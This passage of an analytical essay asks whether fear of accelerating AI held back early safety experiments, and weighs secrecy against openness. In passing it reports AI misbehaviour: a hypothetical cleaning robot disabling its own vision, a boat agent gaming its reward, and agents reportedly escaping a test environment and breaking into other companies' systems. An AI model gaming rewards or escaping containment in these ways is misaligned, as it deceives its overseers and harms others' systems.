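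Companies are much more secretive about how they build their strongest models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, citing competition as well as safety. This secrecy also makes it hard to settle the argument about interpretability. A company that used interpretability research to improve its model would have a commercial reason not to say so, and the people most worried about such an advance would also prefer that it not be made public.

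## How much of the delay avoidance explains

Between 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet competition, and 2016, hardly anybody ran safety experiments on neural networks. People who feared speeding up AI held back a good deal, but most did so after 2016, and usually by withholding papers and avoiding conversations rather than by forgoing experiments.

| Who, and when | What they held back | Reason they gave at the time | Before 2016? | Safety experiments on neural networks lost |
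|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI from 2013), up to 2013 | Some ideas about AI design | To keep Friendly AI projects ahead of others | Yes | Probably none, since it expected little from neural networks |
| MIRI, 2017 | Exploratory research, and talk about it among colleagues | To avoid making AGI arrive sooner | No | Perhaps a few, if secrecy hastened the end of its machine learning programme |
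| MIRI, from 2018 | Most new results | Risk of helping capabilities, but also freer and faster research | No | Few, since it was mainly looking for alternatives to neural networks |
| Students and engineers, dates mostly unknown | Degrees, jobs and ambitious projects in machine learning | Seldom recorded | Possibly | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2022 | The first version of Claude | Fear of speeding up AI, stated publicly in 2023 | No | None, since Anthropic used Claude for safety research |
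| Conjecture, from 2022 | Findings that might bring AGI sooner | To avoid bringing AGI sooner | No | None known, since its staff kept experimenting |

No person or group clearly passes all three tests for avoidance: they stated the fear at the time, held back before 2016, and would otherwise have run safety experiments on neural networks. The Singularity Institute passes only the first two. MIRI stated the fear much more plainly in 2017 and 2018, but other groups had already begun experimenting by then. Anthropic and Conjecture held back later still, and both kept experimenting. Some students and engineers may have held back before 2016, and some of them might have become good experimenters, but hardly any explained their choice at the time.

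### Who began the experiments

The people who eventually ran safety experiments on neural networks are a biased sample, because anyone the fear stopped entirely would not be among them. But they can explain why they did not start sooner.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed five problems they considered "ready for experimentation today". Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper illustrates the problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. It might have to decide what to throw away without asking about every object. It might also experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or carry habits from the office into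 a factory where they are dangerous.

The paper suggested ways to study each problem. To stop a robot from breaking things, its builders could subtract points according to how much the room differs from its state at the start. But a robot trained this way would also try to stop people from moving anything. Its builders could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, although standing still is not always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. A researcher could test both penalties in a simple simulated room, without a large network or an expensive computer.

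Amodei and colleagues also suggested why so few people had studied such problems. Side effects are more likely in complex environments, and a system may need to be quite sophisticated before it can cheat its reward in a dangerous way. On this view, most earlier systems were too simple to misbehave in ways that would have interested safety researchers.

Amodei had also come to machine learning late. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had studied the brain until AI began to work well, and had been in the machine learning community for about a year and a half when he and his colleagues planned the paper. He had known the safety community's work for a while but found it too abstract to act on. His interest came partly from speech recognition. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could work perfectly for Americans but terribly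 for people with British or Indian accents, and he wanted general principles for preventing such silent failures.

When Wiblin asked whether worries about safety might delay a useful technology, Amodei answered that his research might speed up progress a little, but that the effect was probably minor. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, by the blogger jefftk (2017), he even wanted safety research to be valuable as ordinary machine learning that lets systems do new things, because researchers would then get regular feedback on whether their ideas worked. Someone who feared speeding up AI would have counted that usefulness against a project.

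The first safety teams at AI companies were tiny. In July 2017, OpenAI had about 55 staff, and only Amodei and Christiano were on its safety team, with a third person due to join within weeks. Most of their colleagues thought safety deserved attention, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. After the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, some people told Amodei that it was just machine learning and that they could not see how it related to AGI. Even at a company full of skilled people who took AGI seriously, the usual objection to safety experiments was that they might be useless.

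OpenAI also lost some safety experiments to an engineering problem. Amodei had hoped to use Universe, software that let programs play thousands of browser games, to train a program on one racing game and see how it misbehaved in another. Universe did produce a memorable failure, in which a program steering a boat circled a lagoon collecting targets instead of finishing the race. But connecting to the games through a browser made the learning programs run out of step with one another. The training methods handled this badly, and OpenAI scaled the project back.

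Several early researchers at AI companies had come from the groups where the fear was strongest. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that key people moved from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI. Jan Leike shows how quickly a theorist could change direction. In 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, he presented a game theory result with two MIRI researchers. A year later he was at DeepMind and a co-author of the paper on human preferences. If the people who moved had picked up any fear of speeding up AI, it did not keep them out of companies trying to build AGI.

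### Other reasons for the gap

Most people who knew how to train a neural network did not work on safety, and few of them can have been worried about speeding up AI, since that was their job. In the online discussion *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*, one participant estimated that there were roughly 10,000 capabilities researchers in 2018, and would have been surprised if a careful count differed by more than a factor of ten. If one in a hundred of these researchers had run safety experiments, that group would have outnumbered the entire safety field.

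Until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger says in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young professor with a laboratory and students would have had good career reasons to choose another topic.

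The people who did worry about AI were mostly interested in things other than hands-on machine learning. In 2014, nearly all work on AI safety was done at the Future of Humanity Institute, which focused on humanity's long-term strategy, and at MIRI, which preferred mathematical theory to deep learning. That preference also affected which skills researchers learned, because someone who expects little from neural networks has no reason to spend a year learning to train them.

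Lack of skill and interest lasted well beyond 2016 in some places. Transformer repeats three reasons Krueger heard from safety researchers outside universities for not publishing in machine learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger reported these reasons in 2023, and they concern publishing rather than experiments. Even so, the researchers could easily have mentioned the danger of helping capabilities, and none of the three reasons was about that.

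Money was a more serious obstacle than computing power. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model on a handful of graphics chips. The 2017 experiments with human feedback also needed little computing, and salaries cost far more. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that spending on AI safety was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organizations had some kind of safety programme. Grants from the Future of Life Institute paid for many of the smaller technical projects.

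The experiments began as money arrived and AI became more impressive, while MIRI's fear of speeding up AI was growing. If this fear had been the main obstacle, experiments should have become common when it eased. One weakness of this argument is that the people who began experimenting were mostly not the people who were afraid. Still, the timing suggests that the field could start experimenting without persuading anyone at MIRI to be less cautious.

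### An upper bound from headcounts

A rough calculation can limit how much of the field's effort the fear could have diverted from experiments. MIRI is the only research group of the period known to have held back for this reason, so suppose that nobody elsewhere did. Then

lost share = M × C × F

where M is the fraction of technical safety researchers who worked at MIRI, C is the fraction of MIRI's researchers who could have run experiments on neural networks, and F is the fraction of those whom nothing but the fear prevented from doing so.

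MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. According to MIRI (2017), its research team had doubled in 2015 and then grown more slowly, which suggests about three researchers at the end of 2014 and six at the end of 2015. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) wrote that nine additions since the end of 2017 would bring the team to 20, which implies 11 at the end of 2017. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) mentions three new research staff that year, which makes 14 by the end of 2018. MIRI may have counted engineers in the later totals but not in the 2016 total, so some of the apparent growth after 2016 may come from a change in who was counted.

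*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts the rest of the field at the end of 2016 at the equivalent of three to four full-time researchers at DeepMind and 0.5 to 1.5 at OpenAI and Google Brain. Adding MIRI brings the total to about 11.5, excluding academics with grants. In September 2018, a participant in the discussion about headcounts had a spreadsheet of 37 researchers outside MIRI who focused on safety and 38 who worked on it part-time. Adding 14 for MIRI to the 37 gives 51. No comparable count exists for 2014, so the calculation treats MIRI as the whole technical field that year, which makes MIRI's share as large as possible.

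C is harder to estimate. A newsletter carried by the Future of Life Institute (2016) announced that half of MIRI's research team would work on its machine learning agenda. Half is a high estimate for the early years, because most of that agenda was mathematics. It may be too low for later years, because by the end of 2019 MIRI's recent hires included Jeremy Schlatter, who had contributed to an OpenAI program that played the video game Dota 2, and it was about to add Seraphina Nix, who had done research on deep reinforcement learning.

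| Date | MIRI | Whole field | M | Lost share if C = ½ and F = 1 | Lost share if C = ½ and F = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 3 | 3 (nobody else counted) | 100% | 50% | 13% |
| End of 2016 | 7 | 11.5 | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Late 2018 | 14 | 51 | 27% | 14% | 3% |

If F is 1, everyone at MIRI who could have experimented on neural networks would have done so without the fear of speeding up AI. This gives the upper bound for C = ½. If everyone at MIRI had been able to run experiments, each figure would double.

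The upper bound depends even more on the size of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that there were more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while an earlier edition had put the number below 50. With 100 researchers in the field, MIRI's seven would be 7% of the total, and the upper bound for 2016 would fall from 30% to about 4%. Measured by spending, MIRI's budget of $1.75 million was 27% of the field's total in 2016, which gives an upper bound of 13%, although the field's total includes work on strategy and outreach. For 2018, counting each part-time researcher as half a person would lower the bound from 14% to 10%.

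Percentages also make the early losses look larger than they were. MIRI's year-end headcounts from 2014 to 2018 add up to 41 researcher-years, so if C is one half, the fear could have diverted about 20 of them. Only four or five of those 20 fall in 2014 and 2015, before experiments had properly begun. In 2018 alone, full-time researchers outside MIRI did about 37 researcher-years of work, though much of that was not experimental either.

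But a few people can matter a lot at the start of a field. OpenAI's safety team had only two members when it published the method for learning from human preferences with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. If one or two people at MIRI had begun similar work in 2014, they might have brought the first experiments forward by a year or more and given others something to build on. Avoidance could therefore have delayed the work by much more than the share of effort it removed would suggest.

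This possibility depends on F, the least certain number in the calculation. The evidence suggests F was near zero in 2014 and 2015, because MIRI saw no imminent danger in existing knowledge in 2013 and was still sharing its machine learning problems openly in 2016. F may have been higher in 2017, when the machine learning team was breaking up and MIRI was becoming secretive. But OpenAI and DeepMind were running experiments by then, so MIRI could no longer have delayed the start.

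### What researchers say about the field's mistakes

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them whether the field had made any big mistakes. Nine criticized the field's reliance on long theoretical arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom (McLean 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety*). Four made a similar criticism of research, mostly past research, and two of these singled out MIRI's work on idealized models of reasoning. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought that past projects that relied only on theory had not worked very well.

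Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, defended the theoretical work, arguing that researchers had little scope for experiments at the time because no highly capable general-purpose models existed. He now thought that the best work was all empirical, but said it had looked much less promising three or four years earlier. By this account, researchers did neglect experiments, but reasonably. The explanation fits problems such as deception, which are hard to study in a weak system. It fits less well for side effects or reward hacking, which researchers could study in simple games.

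Fear of speeding up AI came up mainly in discussions of secrecy. Ajeya Cotra thought some researchers, such as those at MIRI, had been too secretive because they worried about helping developers build more capable AI and attracting investment to AGI. Adam Gleave also thought many groups should be less secretive, although he considered hyping AI one of the field's big mistakes. These complaints concern unpublished results, and McLean does not report anyone saying the fear had stopped them or a colleague from running an experiment.

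More of the experts complained about too little caution. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, because concern about safety had helped create all three and they were arguably making AGI come sooner.

The interviews cannot settle the question. McLean chose people partly for their variety of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach, and he warned that they might not represent the field. He approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, so the interviews include no one from the organization whose fear is best documented to explain its choices. He also did not ask everyone about every topic, so when he reports that nine people held a view, the other eight may have agreed, disagreed or never considered it. None of his standard questions asked whether fear of speeding up AI had kept anyone from hands-on machine learning.

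### People who never entered the field

The headcounts leave out people who avoided machine learning altogether, and counting them could change the answer. If five students who would have become safety experimenters gave up the idea in 2014 for fear of advancing capabilities, the field lost more people than MIRI had on its research team. These students would have published nothing and appeared in no survey of safety researchers, and their friends might remember only that they chose another subject.

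It is doubtful that many students avoided machine learning for this reason. In 2014 two organizations did nearly all the work on AI safety, so relatively few students can have known the argument against advancing capabilities well enough to act on it. Most accounts of students who worried that a machine learning PhD would speed up AI date from 2018 or later. By then, would-be researchers greatly outnumbered the available places, so someone else could take the place of a worried student who stayed away. MIRI reported that a summer programme it ran with CFAR received over 170 applications for 30 places in 2018, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. However, the programme was mostly mathematical, so its applicants would not necessarily have replaced a talented machine learning engineer.

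The record also omits MIRI's private experiments. If some of them involved neural networks, the fear prevented less machine learning work at MIRI than the calculation suggests. MIRI could settle this by publishing a list of its old projects. To find the missing students, somebody would have to ask people who attended early talks and workshops on AI risk, including those who never worked on it, what they had considered studying between 2012 and 2016 and why they decided against it.

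## Whether the caution was worth its cost

In the online argument that followed ChatGPT's release, the participant who was almost certainly Paul Christiano proposed a simple way to decide whether a safety project is worth doing:

value = S − X × A

S is the safety progress the project makes, and A is how much sooner it causes dangerous AI to arrive. If S is measured in years of the safety field's work at its present pace and A in calendar years, X is the number of years of work the field loses when dangerous AI arrives a year early. A project that achieves a month's worth of safety work and brings dangerous AI a week closer is worth doing if X is 1, but not if X is 5, because the field then loses five weeks' work.

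Christiano did not give X a value, and people disagree about it because they disagree about what anyone would do with more time. The lost time would come from the final years, when the field may have many more researchers, and models advanced enough to show the problems they worry about. Governments also need time to pass laws. Someone should set X well above 1 if they expect those years to be the most productive, or if they agree with Soares that certain insights have to come one after another. X is lower for someone who thinks researchers learn mainly from new models, because delaying the models would also delay the research. It could be negative for someone who thinks, as Bostrom did in 2002, that having superintelligence early would help with other dangers.

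*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) advised safety researchers to improve the ratio of safety to general capabilities, and advised the most cautious to avoid advancing capabilities even as a side effect. Christiano objected that, if every unit of progress takes about the same labour, ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress are better than one unit of safety progress alone.

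A made-up example shows how much the two rules can differ. Suppose 500 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and a unit is one person's work for a year. The larger project adds 0.02 years of the safety field's work and brings AI 0.0001 years closer, which is less than an hour. The cleaner project adds 0.002 years of safety work and brings AI no closer. By Christiano's formula, the cleaner project is better only if X is above 180. For ordinary side effects, people can disagree widely about X and still make the same choice.

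The formula leaves out how safety research can affect which systems companies release. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that nobody would sell a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, because it would not be profitable. Research that fixes the obvious failures could make a company willing to release a system whose rarer failures are much worse. Such apparent safety progress may do harm even if it doesn't speed up AI research. Hendrycks and Mazeika accepted that a false sense of security is a danger to watch for, but noted that many companies had no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them.

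### How much safety research speeds up AI

Christiano's rough guess was also that if 10% of researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought that even an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities would probably speed it up by only about 3%, because the field is already crowded and progress depends so much on computing power.

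If progress is 1% faster, ten years' worth takes 10 ÷ 1.01 = 9.90 years and ends about 36 days sooner. If it is 3% faster, it takes 9.71 years and ends about 106 days sooner. To save the 36 days, safety researchers would have to avoid every side effect for a decade. That caution would do more harm than good if it slowed their own work by more than about 1% with X at 1, or about 5% with X at 5. A secrecy rule that keeps researchers from hearing about each other's mistakes could easily slow them by more than 5%.

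The percentages are guesses by someone defending his own work, and he said people should look at the facts of each case. They are also averages, so they are a poor guide to a rare insight with a large effect. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of producing an idea that brings dangerous AI two years closer. The expected loss is about seven days, so five such projects would do as much expected harm as the whole field's ordinary side effects over ten years. The average is therefore the wrong number to use for an unusual project like MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent.

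Conjecture argued that even small advances can matter a lot because progress compounds. It illustrated this with a graph in which a slight increase now leads to a lethal AI much sooner. A critic replied that the "small" increase in the graph equaled the progress the whole field would otherwise make in a third to a half of the time left before the catastrophe. An effect that large would require something like a way to get GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's computing power.

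The critic also questioned the mathematics. If capabilities C grow exponentially, then dC/dt = kC, and an advance that multiplies C by 1 + b brings every later level forward by ln(1 + b)/k. If capabilities double every year, for example, a sudden 10% gain brings later levels forward by about 50 days. That lead stays the same even as the gap in capability widens, so compounding adds nothing to the harm. A defender of the graph answered with the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year. This example is a better reason for concern, because the simple equation leaves out investors spending more after an impressive result, as they did after ChatGPT.

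Conjecture also warned that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher ignored them. But Christiano's estimate of less than 1% already includes that combined effect, since he assumed that nobody in the safety field worried about externalities.

### The case for holding back

Because researchers can publish a result later but cannot take it back once it is published, they have reason to delay when nobody knows how dangerous it is. This does not justify avoiding experiments, since they can train a network privately and decide whether to publish after seeing what happens.

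The effects of starting late can also be hard to undo. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They believe that methods for anomaly detection (noticing inputs unlike the training data) are more mature because researchers began working on them early. Secrecy also delays criticism, as it did for Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI.

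Another argument for holding back is that safety researchers may have unusually useful ideas. One participant in the ChatGPT discussion thought the ability to picture AGI and the interest in designs other than bigger networks were concentrated among people worried about safety. If so, an estimate based on how many safety researchers there are understates their influence. Christiano replied that capabilities researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and that most such ideas make no difference.

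Conjecture's example of an idea that stayed obscure was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before answering. For a few years it was known mainly to a small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run by a language model. Once the technique was public, companies began training models to reason this way. Conjecture thought the delay had slowed progress drastically, though the critic asked how it knew. The example supports keeping a powerful idea private, since others may take years to notice it. But people experimenting with a game discovered this one, and safety researchers could not have prevented that discovery by staying out of machine learning.

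Safety researchers and their supporters probably sped up AI more by helping to create companies than by running experiments. Someone at MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, conceded that if building up the safety field led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, it has probably done much more harm than good so far. They also estimated that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 would not be crazy. Former MATS participants held about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, so by either estimate the training was well worth it. Someone who refused to train a network in 2014 did nothing to stop these companies from forming, and gave up a chance to influence the people who worked there.

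Even if somebody else will find an idea anyway, a researcher who waits misses the practice of working on it. Christiano had some sympathy for waiting when an experiment needs a stronger model than anyone has built. He thought safety researchers should not build bigger models sooner just to study them, because most of the easy discoveries would still be available later. However, a researcher who avoids side effects indefinitely never makes those discoveries. And if others are about to publish the same idea, publishing it first does little harm.

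Conjecture wanted people to demand overwhelming evidence before advancing capabilities, because money and prestige push them to find excuses for doing so. Someone who had worked on DeepMind's alignment team answered that many alignment researchers feel the opposite pressure. They are uncomfortable about contributing to a catastrophe, their friends approve of safety work and disapprove of capabilities work, and some would rather solve mathematical or philosophical puzzles than do machine learning engineering. For those researchers, fear of speeding up AI may have been a convenient reason to avoid work they would have disliked.

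### Whether measurement can separate safety from capabilities

Much of this argument would be unnecessary if researchers could tell in advance which safety work improves AI in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested measuring how much a method improves both a specific safety score and a general one, such as accuracy at recognizing images. When they compared image classifiers, they found methods that improved anomaly detection without much gain in accuracy, so a researcher could choose to work on those.

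In 2024 both men joined a larger study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), of whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure anything other than general ability. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks and combined each model's scores into a single number, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on it also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

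| What a high safety score means | Correlation with general capabilities |
|---|---|
| Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Resists human-written prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

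Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capabilities. A company could improve its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as safety progress, which they called safetywashing. They also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capabilities.

The answer sometimes depends on which formula is used. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. The Brier score is a common measure that averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Much of the score therefore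 reflects accuracy, and across language models the Brier score and accuracy had a correlation of 0.96. A measure that isolates errors in confidence had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20.

These correlations show which safety scores tend to rise as models improve, but not whether a particular research project helped someone build a stronger model. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their results do not settle the dispute over interpretability. A test of general ability can also miss a commercial effect. Feedback training initially lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests, so Ren and colleagues' method might not have flagged it as a capabilities externality, though it is the most prominent one in the field's history.

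A pattern found in a few models can easily disappear in a larger group, which is a further reason for care. In the more recent *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. When they gave equal weight to correct verdicts on safe and unsafe records, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. When they counted only the safe records, the correlation was 0.85 among the first nine models they tried but fell to 0.16 in the larger group.

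*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually rank models in a similar order, while tests of the same safety property often do not. Researchers who cannot agree on how to measure bias or refusal will struggle to show that they have improved it separately from capabilities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that safety depends on who uses a system and for what. A model's ability to teach chemistry, for example, can also help someone do harm.

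Still, safety work can be partly separated from capability work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerabilities by more than general progress would predict. Researchers worried about speeding up AI can therefore choose machine learning topics that are less likely to do so. They could have done this in 2014 too, for example by testing penalties for breaking things in a small simulated room, which would have given companies very little they could use.

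### One person's refusal and a collective slowdown

The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) imagined a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belong to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties, as AI companies and safety researchers did. It described two less friendly approaches. One is to disapprove of friends who take capabilities jobs, which can at most persuade individuals to stay out. The other is to campaign for regulation, which applies to everyone.

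One researcher's refusal to work on capabilities would delay AI far less than a slowdown across all companies. If 10% more capabilities researchers add 3% to the speed of progress, one extra person among 10,000 adds about 0.003%. Over ten years, that person's refusal would delay AI by between two and three hours. A brilliant researcher might matter a thousand times more than the average one, but their refusal would still delay AI by only about four months. If every company worked at half speed for two years, the delay would be a year.

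Companies have a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on it after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. A company may want the whole industry to slow down but keep going because it fears its rivals will. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt.

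On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the collective version of this problem. They asked the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build more advanced AI. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

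The signatories wanted the tools to be ready if a slowdown ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the request and would have gone somewhat further. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, saying that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026).

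All the signatories worked for companies building frontier AI, which some safety researchers had refused to do. Their jobs made the letter newsworthy, and a similar request from 1,300 people who had avoided machine learning would have been much easier to ignore. This supports the argument that researchers who individually withdraw give up influence. But some of the signatories had also helped speed up the AI development they now wanted the power to slow, and since the letter has not yet slowed anything, it is not evidence that their influence was worth the acceleration.

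### Judging the caution by what people knew

In 2014 there was a reasonable argument for keeping some ideas private. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might decide who built the first powerful AI, and no one could rule that out. If he was right, it was dangerous to publish an original idea about how to build a mind. But this did not justify avoiding small experiments that used published methods. A researcher who trained an existing network on misleading pictures, to see what it had learned, would have told capabilities researchers little about making it stronger. Almost nobody else was doing safety experiments, so even modest results would have been valuable. The experiment would have sped up AI so little that it would have been worthwhile even for someone who gave great weight to that harm. Refusing to run it for fear of speeding up AI would have been a mistake at the time, although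 the evidence suggests that few people made it.

By 2018 the case for openness about neural networks was stronger. OpenAI and DeepMind had shown that safety researchers could get useful results from them, and far more people were able to repeat any discovery. Secrecy still made sense for MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent, because few others seemed likely to find one. Making secrecy the default for nearly everything else is harder to defend. Soares knew that the policy would leave MIRI with less feedback and fewer collaborators and recruits, and he could not point to a specific danger in most of what it covered. MIRI could have kept the search for an alternative secret and reviewed other work case by case, much as it did with Evan Hubinger's.

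In 2026, the early caution looks less useful than it did at the time. Bigger networks and more money sped up AI much more than any idea MIRI is known to have withheld, and MIRI's most ambitious secret project largely failed. The fear had some basis, because learning from human feedback helped companies sell AI, but they could probably have built a usable assistant without it before long.

An extra year is also probably more valuable now than it was in 2014, because there are many more safety researchers to use it and AI companies' own employees want governments to be able to provide one. This strengthens the case for a collective slowdown more than the case for individual refusal, because the capabilities field has grown too, so one person's work contributes a smaller share of any speedup.

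The best reason to doubt this judgement is that successful secrecy leaves no public evidence. Steven Byrnes said he regularly withholds ideas that anyone building AGI would eventually need. If one of those ideas, or one that somebody at MIRI kept private, would have brought dangerous AI several years closer, withholding it could outweigh everything the field lost through caution. Nobody can check this without asking people to reveal those ideas.
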